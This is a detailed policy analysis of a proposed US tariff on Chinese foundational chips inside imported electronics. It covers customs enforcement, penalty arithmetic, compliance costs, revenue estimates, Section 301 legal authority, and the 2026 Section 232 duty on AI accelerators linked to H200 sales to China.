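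CBP can audit the declarations afterwards. It could compare an importer's records with the designer's orders to its foundries, which would expose many false claims about American-branded chips. A chip from a foreign designer that sells through a foreign distributor would be much harder to check. Phillips-Robins points out that CBP has new funding and plans to hire 5,000 customs officers over four years, though few are likely to be electronics specialists.

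An inspector would learn very little by opening the router. The print on a chip usually identifies the brand and the part, but BIS reports that chips often have no visible feature showing who fabricated them or where. A laboratory can remove the package and examine the silicon under a microscope. That might be worth doing in a fraud case, but nobody could do it for routine shipments.

Enforcement therefore has to rely heavily on penalties. Under section 592 of the Tariff Act of 1930, CBP can collect the unpaid duty on a false declaration and add a penalty. The maximum penalty is twice the unpaid duty for negligence, four times for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud.

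### The forced-labour law

Phillips-Robins accepts that a tariff based on self-reporting would be open to fraud, but he argues that the United States already enforces the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in a similar way. The law, in force since June 2022, bans imports made with forced labour in China's Xinjiang region. CBP can't detect forced labour by inspecting a finished product, just as it can't tell which foundry made the chips inside. Importers are therefore responsible for knowing their supply chains, and CBP investigates suspected violations.

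The comparison does show that Congress can require companies to trace inputs through several layers of suppliers. But the forced-labour law puts much more pressure on importers than a component tariff would. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, breaks the ban. CBP can stop the shipment, and the importer needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome the presumption. A company will spend much more on tracing to avoid losing a whole container of routers than to get a $6 duty right.

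CBP can enforce the forced-labour law by concentrating on shipments linked to one region or to listed companies. A chip tariff would require it to verify the amount of Chinese chips in a large share of all electronics imports, because those chips are legal and appear in most electronic products. The forced-labour law is a better precedent for a tariff that presumes undocumented chips are Chinese than for one that relies on importers' own reports.

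### The federal procurement ban

The procurement ban is a closer comparison because it concerns chips. Congress passed it in December 2022 as section 5949 of the annual defence act. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Officials can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government.

The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, set out how this would work in a proposed rule published in February, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It accepted comments until 20 April, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

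Under the proposal, a company bidding for a contract would make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that its products contain no banned chips. If it didn't know whether they did, it would have to ask its immediate suppliers to inquire and certify, and they would do the same with theirs. It could rely on a supplier's certificate in good faith unless it had reason to doubt it. A contractor that later discovered a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. Prompt reporting would protect the contractor from civil liability if another company made the product. If the contractor made the product itself, it would also have to show a serious effort to find and remove the chips.

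The FAR Council would not require outside audits. It considered asking for a hardware bill of materials, which lists the parts in a product, but decided against it because of the likely cost and the electronics industry's current level of use of such lists. A component tariff would need more information than the ban does, because an importer would have to count or value the Chinese chips in a product, while a contractor has to establish only whether a few named companies made any of them. The government will struggle to demand a parts list from every importer of electronics if it thinks that is too much to ask of its own suppliers.

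The ban may still make a later tariff easier to run. Because it covers ordinary commercial products and even very small purchases, many electronics companies will already have to question their suppliers. The Commerce Department is considering a public list of companies that have certified their products free of banned chips, and CBP could accept the same certificates where the two rules overlap. However, National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* notes that contractors could go on using the banned chips in their own operations, unlike the telecoms equipment covered by an earlier ban. Products they sell only to private customers could also contain the banned chips.

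### When CBP collects only some of the duty

The formula for cancelling a Chinese discount assumed that the importer always pays. Suppose that it pays only with probability q. The expected duty rate is then qt, and the Chinese chip costs as much as its rival when

p(1 − d)(1 + qt) = p

which gives

t = d/(q(1 − d)).

When Chinese chips sell at a 50% discount and the chance of paying the duty is one in two, the rate needed to offset the discount is 200%, twice the rate under full enforcement. For the router, a 100% duty on $6 of Chinese chips adds an expected $3, which brings their total to $9, compared with $12 for the alternatives. At 200%, the duty is $12 and adds an expected $6, so both options have an expected cost of $12.

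Raising the rate is a problem because importers aren't all equally likely to pay the tariff. An honest importer always pays, and at 200% its Chinese chips cost $18, far more than is needed to cancel the discount. A dishonest importer that expects to escape detection pays nothing at either rate, and the higher rate doubles what it saves by lying.

Penalties work better because they fall on the importers who lie. Let q now be the chance of catching a false declaration, and m the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid duty. An importer that hides its Chinese chips expects to pay a rate of q(1 + m)t. With q = 0.5 and a penalty equal to the duty (m = 1), the expected rate is t, so a 100% tariff is enough again. Beyond that point, declaring the chips is cheaper than hiding them, so heavier penalties don't increase the effective rate.

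Hiding the chips is no longer profitable once q reaches 1/(1 + m). At the maximum penalty for negligence, CBP would have to catch one false declaration in three, and at the maximum for gross negligence, one in five. The maximum penalty for fraud is a much stronger deterrent here because it depends on the router's value, which is far larger than the duty. A $400 penalty for evading $6 is about 67 times the duty, so catching one fraud in 68 would be enough. But CBP would have to prove intent, and an importer that never asked its suppliers is more likely to look careless than fraudulent.

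Phillips-Robins argues that even an imperfectly enforced tariff would make manufacturers hesitate to use Chinese chips. The survey partly supports this. Where American chip suppliers could compare wafer prices, the median price at Chinese foundries was only 10% lower. A 100% tariff would cancel a 10% discount if importers expected to pay it one time in nine. Chinese companies selling chips under their own brands may offer larger discounts, and several suppliers told BIS that Chinese expansion was already pushing prices down. But if discounts stayed close to 2024 levels, a tariff could remove the financial reason to choose Chinese chips even if it was not collected on most of them.

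A tariff could change where companies buy chips only if they have a choice of foundry. American suppliers told BIS that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips they had made at Chinese foundries. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), reports that chip designers are also concerned about weak investment in mature-node foundries outside China. Until someone builds that capacity, a tariff on those chips raises costs without changing where companies buy them.

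### When the paperwork costs more than the duty

The law firm Sidley warns in *USTR Launches New Section 301 Investigation Into Legacy Chinese Semiconductors* that tracing Chinese chips could be "a daunting and potentially expensive task". The FAR Council's estimates for the procurement ban give a rough idea of the expense. The Council expects a contractor to spend about $1,118 on its inquiry in the first year and each supplier to spend $380. It has no data on how many suppliers will have to inquire, so it assumes five per contractor, which brings the total for a contractor and its suppliers to about $3,018.

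At $6 of duty per router, the paperwork would cost more than the duty for an importer of fewer than about 500 routers. If each router had only one Chinese chip and the duty were $0.50 per router, the break-even point would be about 6,000 routers. An importer whose routers had no Chinese chips would owe nothing, but someone would still have to spend the $3,018 to establish that. Complying with a tariff would probably cost more than complying with the ban, because importers would have to report the number or value of the chips and update it whenever a supplier changed a part.

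The objection is much weaker for large companies. The 97 companies in the survey used roughly $1.4 billion of Chinese-made chips. If the three largest users account for 80% of that by value, the other 94 average about $3 million each, and a 100% duty on even a small part of that would exceed the few thousand dollars per product line that tracing costs. Phillips-Robins also considers the tracing itself a benefit, since a company that doesn't know where its chips come from can't prepare for a cutoff.

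Redesign costs more than paperwork. The FAR Council estimates that removing banned chips from a manufactured product costs $150,000 to $500,000, so the $200,000 assumed for the router is near the low end. A company selling 1,000 routers would pay the $6 duty on each one rather than spend $200 each on a redesign.

CBP could spare small importers the tracing by offering a fixed charge, say $10 per router. An importer that owed $6 per router would save $4 on each by documenting its chips, so it would need to import more than about 750 routers to recover the $3,018. Smaller importers could pay the $10. But a company whose routers each contained $20 of Chinese chips would also choose the fixed charge, and would pay half of what it owed under a 100% duty. A higher charge would close that gap, but small importers would pay more too.

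## The proposed tariff on Chinese foundational chips

Making importers trace their chips is worth the expense only if relying on Chinese foundational chips is dangerous and a tariff would reduce that reliance. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that both are true. He writes that China is adding capacity so quickly that it could soon control the market, and Beijing could then threaten to cut off supply. The chips cost so little that taxing them would barely affect consumer prices. Most American buyers haven't moved to Chinese suppliers yet, so the tariff would only have to keep them from switching.

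### China's share of the market

Phillips-Robins put China's share of foundational chip capacity at about 30% in 2025 and expected it to pass 40% by 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) gives similar figures, citing an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that China made 34% of the world's foundational chips in 2024 and adding that the share could exceed 38% by 2030. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened its chip case with *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation; Hearing; and Request for Public Comments* (2024), which projected that China would have about half of the world's capacity by 2029. That forecast is higher but covers only foundational logic chips, which process data.

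The problem looks more urgent under some forecasts than others. China's share of chips in the 28 to 65 nanometre range rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, or 4.5 percentage points a year. The lower forecast, a rise from 34% in 2024 to 38% in 2030, works out to less than one point a year. The two sets of figures cover slightly different chips, but if the lower forecast is right, much of the shift has already happened.

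A bigger problem for the argument is that Chinese factories may sell mainly to Chinese customers. Beijing plans for domestic production to meet 80% of China's chip demand by 2030. If the new factories mostly make chips that China used to import, American router makers needn't buy from them. Foreign chipmakers would still lose Chinese customers and some of the revenue that keeps their factories running, but an American tariff can't restore those sales.

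Still, Chinese planners have also aimed at exports. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), which concluded the investigation, cites a target of 56% of sales in the international market. So Phillips-Robins's claim about capacity is well supported, but the claim about American dependence is a forecast. In the Commerce Department's 2024 survey, Chinese foundries made under 3% of the chips in American companies' products.

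### What Beijing could do with it

Phillips-Robins compares chips to rare earths, the metals used in magnets and motors. When China stopped supplying them in 2025, Ford's chief executive told the White House that his production lines were shutting down. USTR adds that China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. Miller testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP that losing even a small volume of foundational chips during the pandemic cost many billions of dollars. Even if China supplies only a small share of these chips, losing them could stop production, because a carmaker can't finish a car that lacks a one-dollar chip.

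However, China already has similar leverage through other goods. The Federation of American Scientists lists generic drugs, critical minerals and printed circuit boards among the goods for which the United States relies on China. Every router needs a circuit board, so Beijing could disrupt much the same production by withholding boards, even if all the chips came from elsewhere. Ending reliance on Chinese chips is therefore worth less while the United States still depends on China for these other goods.

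The best reply is that lost chip production is unusually hard to rebuild. Many foundational chips are specialised, and Phillips-Robins expects recovering the expertise and factories to make them would be slow and expensive. Stockpiles would help in the meantime. A company that makes 100,000 routers a year, each with $6 of Chinese chips, could hold a year's supply for $600,000, giving it time to redesign the product. But a stockpile would not keep factories outside China in business, and a carmaker would have to store hundreds of different parts.

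### A small tax on a cheap part

Foundational chips made up 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40% of their value, according to the Congressional Research Service. The average foundational chip therefore sells for about an eleventh of the price of the average advanced one. If a $400 router contains $6 of Chinese chips, a 100% duty on them would add $6, or 1.5%, to its price. Even if the tariff raised $3 billion a year, that would equal about 0.1% of the $3.1 trillion of goods the United States imports, a total given in *President Biden Adds, Increases, and Maintains Tariffs on Chinese Goods*.

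These sums leave out the cost of tracing and redesign, which can exceed the duty for a small importer. Also, if the duty is too small for a shopper to notice, a manufacturer might not bother to avoid it. Phillips-Robins answers that electronics companies try to save every dollar on parts. That is plausible for a company that makes 100,000 routers and would owe $600,000 a year, but less so for a small one.

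### Stopping buyers before they switch

The price gap the tariff must offset is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate by the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, that Chinese chips were 20% to more than 30% cheaper than others in 2022 and 2023. A 43% duty on chip value would cancel a 30% discount, while a much lower duty would cancel the 10% gap that the Commerce survey found for wafers.

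On these figures, the 100% rate in Phillips-Robins's example is more than enough to cancel the discount. But the price data are at least two years old, and Chinese capacity has grown since. If discounts are now close to 50%, a 100% duty would barely cancel them. The Federation suggests a rate of 200% or higher, which would cancel a discount of two-thirds.

Even a high tariff may not persuade companies that already use Chinese chips to switch. If Chinese chips sell at a 30% discount, replacing the router's $6 of Chinese chips with non-Chinese equivalents would cost $8.57. A 100% duty would raise the price of the Chinese chips to $12, so switching would save $3.43 per router, and a company would need to sell about 58,000 routers to recover the cost of a $200,000 redesign. A tariff would therefore do little to remove Chinese chips from older products with small sales.

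Buyers who avoid Chinese chips need other suppliers. Phillips-Robins says the European Union, Japan and Taiwan have plenty of capacity to make foundational chips and could expand it, though American suppliers had no alternative foundry for nearly a third of their Chinese-made chips. By his count, only about $4 billion of the $39 billion in manufacturing incentives under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American subsidy law, has gone to foundational chips.

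The Federation argues that the tariff itself would help, because companies will build factories elsewhere only if Chinese chips can't undercut them in the American market. It acknowledges that, without allied tariffs, global manufacturers might keep designing products around Chinese chips and leave Americans with a worse choice of products. If the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, as Miller assumes, this seems a real possibility, especially for products sold mostly elsewhere.

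Another way to influence new designs is to put tariffs on selected products, such as refrigerators, and exempt each model that an independent agency certifies as "China chip free". The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) proposes this in *Legacy Chips*. Like a whole-product duty, it would give manufacturers a strong reason to replace every Chinese chip. But the same part can come from different foundries in different batches, so the agency would have to keep checking supplier records after approving a model.

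### Would it raise a few billion dollars?

Phillips-Robins estimates that a 100% component tariff could raise a few billion dollars a year, enough to cover the cost of running it. He starts from the companies in the Commerce survey, which he says import about $1.5 billion of Chinese chips a year and represent about a sixth of world chip sales. Multiplying their imports by six gives about $9 billion a year.

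The $9 billion is closer to a worldwide total than an American one, because the survey measured the chips these companies used, and they sell many of their products abroad. If Americans account for a quarter of it, the American total is about $2.3 billion. Some of those chips already owe the 50% duty because they enter the United States on their own, to go into products made in American factories.

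An estimate based on imports is lower. Miller's data suggest that $50 billion to $90 billion of chips enter the country each year inside other goods. Chinese foundries made 1.3% of the chips in the survey by value. If the same share held for imports, the tariff would apply to $650 million to $1.2 billion of chips a year. A 100% tariff would raise $3 billion only if the Chinese share were between 3.3% and 6%.

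It could be that high, because the survey covered large American companies, many of them in industries such as cars and defence, and cheap gadgets from Chinese brands probably contain more Chinese chips. But three companies accounted for most of the Chinese chip use in the survey, so any estimate based on it could be far off. The available figures fit about $1 billion to $2 billion better than "a few billion", even before buyers respond to the tariff.

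The revenue from a duty on chip value is

R = t × V × (1 − a) × c

where t is the tariff rate, V is the value of Chinese chips in imports before the tariff, a is the share that buyers replace, and c is the share of the duty that customs collects. With a 100% rate and $2 billion of chips, the most the tariff can raise is $2 billion. If buyers replace half of the chips, it raises $1 billion. If customs then collects only half of what importers owe, it raises $500 million. Price cuts by Chinese sellers would reduce the total further.

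The tariff therefore raises the most revenue if no buyers switch suppliers, which makes it a poor way to pay for enforcement. As buyers leave Chinese foundries, receipts fall, but CBP still has to check the declarations of importers who say they have no Chinese chips. Revenue could also mislead anyone judging whether the policy works, because it may stay flat even if the tariff stops Chinese chips from doubling their share of American products.

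### The Section 301 case

In December 2024, under the outgoing Biden administration, USTR opened an investigation into China's foundational chips that could have led to such a tariff. It covered chips, including those inside products for industries such as cars, medical devices and telecommunications, and wafers made of silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. Sidley thought the emphasis on finished products might be a sign that component tariffs were coming. China refused to hold consultations. USTR received 26 written comments and held a hearing in March 2025.

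The Trump administration announced its findings on 23 December 2025. USTR counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors over 25 years, which together set 170 numerical targets. It reasoned that Chinese companies could meet their market-share targets only by displacing foreign companies. It found China's conduct unreasonable because the state directs companies and gives them advantages that a market would not, because their expansion ignores market forces, and because China creates dependence that it can exploit. USTR said this harmed American commerce through lost sales, weak investment and the security risks of relying on China.

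After these findings, USTR set the new duty at 0%. It will increase on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The Congressional Research Service says that USTR chose the delay while seeking a trade deal with China. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent notes in *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* that USTR has some power to modify its actions, so the timetable could change. This is a bad design for Phillips-Robins's purposes, because a manufacturer choosing chips now for a product that will be on sale in 2028 doesn't know what the duty will be.

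The action covers Chinese goods in 18 lines of the tariff schedule, including high-purity silicon, wafers prepared for chipmaking, diodes, transistors, and integrated circuits such as processors, memory and amplifiers. The lines don't distinguish chips by the age of their manufacturing process, so an advanced Chinese processor faces the same duty as a foundational one, even though the investigation concentrated on foundational chips.

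The tariff lines also don't include routers, phones or cars. The investigation covered embedded chips, but the resulting tariff will not apply to Chinese chips inside a router from Vietnam, even if the rate rises in 2027.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Duty on $6 of Chinese chips imported separately | Duty on the same chips inside a Vietnamese router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Section 301 duty on chips | In force at 50% | $3 | $0 |
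| December 2025 action | 0% until 23 June 2027, later rate not announced | $0 | $0 |
| Component tariff at 100% | Proposal | Not its target | $6 |

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a tariff on imports containing Chinese chips as an option for Congress. It also suggested that Congress could press USTR to impose the delayed duties immediately.

### What the earlier duty did

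The existing 50% duty comes from a separate case about technology transfer. According to Sheppard Mullin, it began at 25% on 23 August 2018 and doubled on 1 January 2025. Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that USTR has continued the first-term duties on about $50 billion of Chinese goods at the request of American companies. Those goods appear to include chips.

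The main government study of these duties is *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries* (2023), by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent federal agency. The USITC reviewed prices, trade and production in the affected industries from 2018 to 2021 and estimated how much of the change the tariffs caused. It found that import prices rose by about 1% for every 1% of tariff. Foreign sellers did not cut their prices to offset the tariffs, so American importers paid nearly the whole cost.

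The commission estimated that, across all the affected goods, the Section 301 duties reduced imports from China by 13% and raised the value of American production by 0.4% and the prices of American products by 0.2%, according to a law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importers Have Borne Nearly All Costs of Section 301 and 232 Tariffs*. The South China Morning Post's *How much did Trump-era tariffs on China cost Americans* reports that in some of the hardest-hit industries, including semiconductors, prices of Chinese imports rose by as much as 25% in 2021, which is the effect a 25% duty would have if passed on in full.

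Chip imports fell much more than the average. The Federation of American Scientists cites a USITC estimate that the 25% duty cut direct imports of Chinese chips by about 72%. If a 100% component tariff reduced $2 billion of embedded chip imports by the same share, it would raise about $560 million.

It isn't clear that Americans used fewer Chinese chips. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Modification* (2024), which raised the chip duty to 50%, USTR concluded that the tariffs had helped move imports from China to other sources, including American allies. When furniture imports shift this way, a different factory has usually made the product, but the same Chinese chips may have arrived by another route. A company could have put Chinese chips into devices in Vietnam, and American trade data would record only Vietnamese electronics.

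A component tariff would close that route. Buyers would have to find a different foundry instead of a different assembly plant, so imports might fall by less than 72%. The pass-through result is more encouraging for Phillips-Robins. If Chinese chipmakers again don't cut their prices, the duty will remove their price advantage as the formula predicts. But the commission studied tariffs on many kinds of goods, and subsidized chipmakers with empty factories might behave differently. Its data also end before the rate rose to 50%.

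The duties did little overall economic damage. In its 2024 notice, USTR summarized the research as finding that they slightly reduced American economic welfare, increased production in the ten sectors they affected most directly, and had minimal effects on employment and prices across the economy. USTR was justifying a tariff increase, but the commission's figures are consistent with its summary.

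### Could Section 301 reach a Vietnamese router?

Section 301 allows USTR to impose duties on "the goods of" the country it has investigated. If customs law treats a router as Vietnamese, its importer could argue that a case against China gives USTR no power to tax it. The importer of a German car with Chinese chips could make the same argument.

Customs rules already avoid the problem for a few products. *A legal way to avoid China 301 tariff* (2021) describes an official example of a golf club assembled in Mexico from a Taiwanese head, a Chinese shaft and a Mexican grip. The club has several countries of origin, so the importer owes the Section 301 duty on the value of the Chinese shaft. Like the watch bands, the shaft keeps its own origin after assembly, but a chip soldered into a router normally doesn't.

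Another clause of the law gives USTR a better argument. In its 2025 chip notice, USTR explains that it may act against any good or sector "on a non-discriminatory basis or solely against the foreign country concerned". This suggests that USTR could tax routers from every country in response to China's conduct. A duty on only routers that contain Chinese chips would then be a milder use of the same power. An importer might reply that such a duty is discriminatory because it singles out Chinese parts. USTR could answer that the duty applies the same test to every country's routers.

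The closest precedent is a duty on ship-to-shore cranes, which unload container ships. White & Case's *USTR Issues Final Section 301 Actions in China Shipbuilding Investigation* notes that USTR's original proposal covered cranes built anywhere with Chinese components. The final version, in USTR's *Notice of Modification and Proposed Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025), set the rate at 100% of the crane's value. A crane from another country counts as Chinese if it contains any of nine listed Chinese parts, including the boom and the computer equipment that controls the crane. To avoid the duty, the importer has to attest that the crane has none of these parts and that no Chinese-controlled company made it.

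The crane rule is in effect a whole-product component tariff enforced through self-reporting. A Chinese cable reel in a $10 million crane would trigger a $10 million duty. USTR set the duty to begin on 9 November 2025, but the government suspended the shipbuilding measures the next day under a trade truce with China. The rule is good evidence of how USTR interprets its powers, but importers had little time to test that interpretation in court. It would also be easier to apply than a chip rule, because ports buy few cranes and inspectors can locate a part such as the boom.

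More recently, in November 2026, USTR proposed a "nondiscriminatory" duty on certain sugar as part of a Section 301 case against Brazil, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). If USTR can tax other countries' sugar because of Brazil's conduct, it is harder to argue that a case against China can never affect Vietnamese goods.

The courts may not accept USTR's reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026) explains that judges must now interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency. They may also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a measure of extraordinary economic or political importance. The paper discusses these issues for tariffs on dozens of countries, but an importer could also raise them against a component tariff.

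The tariff's design would affect how vulnerable it is to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. A duty on the value of Chinese chips might collect $1 billion or $2 billion a year, which is modest by the standards of recent tariffs. A duty on the full value of every product with a Chinese chip could apply to most electronics imports and would look much more like a sweeping measure that needs explicit congressional approval. In either case, USTR could point out that Section 301 expressly authorises duties, unlike the emergency law in the 2026 Supreme Court case.

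USTR might be able to turn the December 2025 action into a component tariff by modifying it, without a new investigation. In *HMTX Industries v. United States*, a federal appeals court held in September 2025 that USTR could expand its earlier China tariffs by modifying an action that was "no longer appropriate", and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2026. But those tariffs applied to Chinese goods, so the decision doesn't settle whether a modified action can cover Vietnamese goods. USTR would also have to respond properly to public comments, which a lower court found it had at first failed to do in *HMTX*.

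Another option is to rely on a finding against Vietnam itself. USTR made one in November 2026, partly because it believes Vietnam encourages or tolerates the rerouting of goods from other countries. It proposed duties of up to 35%, or $140 on the $400 router if no exemption applied. But the duty would be the same on a router with only Japanese chips, so it would give no one a reason to avoid Chinese ones.

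Vietnam or Germany could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about a component tariff but would be unlikely to get a binding result. Sidley notes that a WTO panel ruled against the first-term Section 301 duties in 2020. The United States appealed to an appellate body that no longer functions.

Section 232 may offer a safer legal basis, because it isn't tied to one country's goods and courts have traditionally given presidents more latitude over tariffs than they give agencies. Phillips-Robins names the Section 232 investigation of semiconductors as one of two cases that could support his proposal. But when President Trump acted on that investigation in January 2026, he taxed AI accelerators.

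## The 2026 tariff on AI accelerators and sales to China

President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026. Starting the next day, it imposed a 25% duty on imports from any country of a small group of AI accelerators and machines that contain them. Most companies that import these chips for use in the United States are exempt. Companies that import them to sell to China must pay the duty and can't claim a refund when the chips leave. The Commerce Department changed its export rules the same week so that Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 to China, but only by sending it through the United States first, where the government can collect the duty.

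### Which chips the tariff covers

The Section 232 investigation found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The commerce secretary recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with other countries and immediately tax a "very narrow category" of chips. In the second, it would impose broader tariffs, with a tariff offset for companies that invest in American production. The tariff on accelerators is part of the first phase.

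A product owes the duty if it passes two tests. It must belong to one of three customs categories, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover computer processing units, certain other computer units, and computer parts. It must also be, or contain, a chip whose performance falls within one of two windows:

- Total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second.
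- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. TPP, the US government's measure of computing power, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second. In one such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Running an AI model consists largely of doing this over and over. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

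Nvidia's data sheet for the main version of the H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, which the official definition of TPP doesn't allow. Without sparsity the speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, which puts it in the first window. AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion operations per second for its MI325X without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 20,919. With a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, the chip falls in the second window.

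| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a tariff window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200, a newer chip, is too powerful for either window, so its importer owes nothing under this tariff. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to cover it. These limits are an odd way to reduce reliance on imported chips, the tariff's stated purpose. Although the proclamation doesn't mention China, they make more sense as a way to tax the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips that Trump had said a month earlier he would let China buy.

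Like the whole-product duty on the router, the tariff applies to the full value of whatever contains the chip. The duty on eight H200s worth $30,000 each would be $60,000. If they arrived inside a $300,000 server, the duty would be $75,000. The server's steel case would add no metal tariff, because products subject to this tariff are exempt from those.

This tariff is much easier to administer than one on Chinese chips would be, because manufacturers publish the performance figures that determine whether it applies. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) lists one filing code for products that owe the 25% and another for products in the three categories whose chips fall outside both windows.

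### Who is exempt

The remaining seven codes are for exempt uses, all in the United States. The most important is for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. The others cover repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industrial equipment such as factory robots, and the public sector. The commerce secretary can add more.

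Some of these categories are broad. A "startup" is any company that securities law classes as an emerging growth company, which can have annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. But a large bank that put H200s in its own 20-megawatt data centre for everyday use would probably have to pay the tariff. The data-centre exemption could also change after the review that was due in July.

An H200 bound for China fits none of the exemptions. An exporter would struggle to claim that testing the chip in an American laboratory is research. The proclamation defines research as systematic study or the systematic application of knowledge, and checking a finished chip against its data sheet is hard to describe that way.

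### From a 15% share to a 25% charge

The Trump administration first tried to take a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue directly. In August 2025 it planned to let the company sell the H20, a much weaker accelerator designed to comply with American export controls, in return for 15% of the proceeds. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

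The plan raised almost nothing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025). The government's 15% share would have been $750 million. But Beijing, citing security concerns, told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that this left about 700,000 chips intended for China without buyers. By November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), which would make the government's share $7.5 million.

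On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The fee was higher than for the H20, and the concession to China was much bigger because the H200 is roughly six times as powerful.

Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Officials apparently also hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Of these aims, only the benefit to taxpayers requires a charge on the sales.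 The other effects would be much the same if Nvidia sold the same chips to China without one.

### The January licensing rule

The second part of the arrangement is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before January, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell an H200 to China. Under the new rule, it reviews applications case by case, provided the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States.

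The rule applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments that go directly from Taiwan to China, as well as chips for a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

The exporter must show that selling to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. The total TPP of a chip's exports to China also can't exceed half of the total TPP shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China.

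Other conditions bar military and intelligence users from getting the chips or using them remotely, so a Chinese cloud company has to screen its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, the cloud company may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) with anyone not named in the application. The application must also describe the buyer's physical security.

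These promises will be difficult to check. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification, but it doesn't explain how it would find out who was using a server in Shanghai. Confirming the chip's performance is easier. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips in each one.

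The licensing limits and the tariff windows don't match. An H100 is weak enough for case-by-case review and was on sale when the rule came out, but it falls outside the tariff windows. In principle, a company with a licence could send H100s through the United States to China without owing the 25% tariff.

### From Taiwan to China through an American laboratory

To have a realistic chance of an export licence, Nvidia has to ship its H200s from Taiwan to the United States first rather than directly to China. When the chips arrive, the importer files a customs entry and owes a duty to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which comes to $7,500 for a chip with a customs value of $30,000. The laboratory tests a sample, and the batch then leaves for China under the export licence, with no US charge on the export.

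An importer that re-exports goods can normally claim a refund of 99% of the duty, called drawback. On a $7,500 duty, it would get back $7,425 and the government would keep $75. The proclamation rules out drawback on this tariff, so the government keeps the full $7,500 even if the chip spends only a few days in the country.

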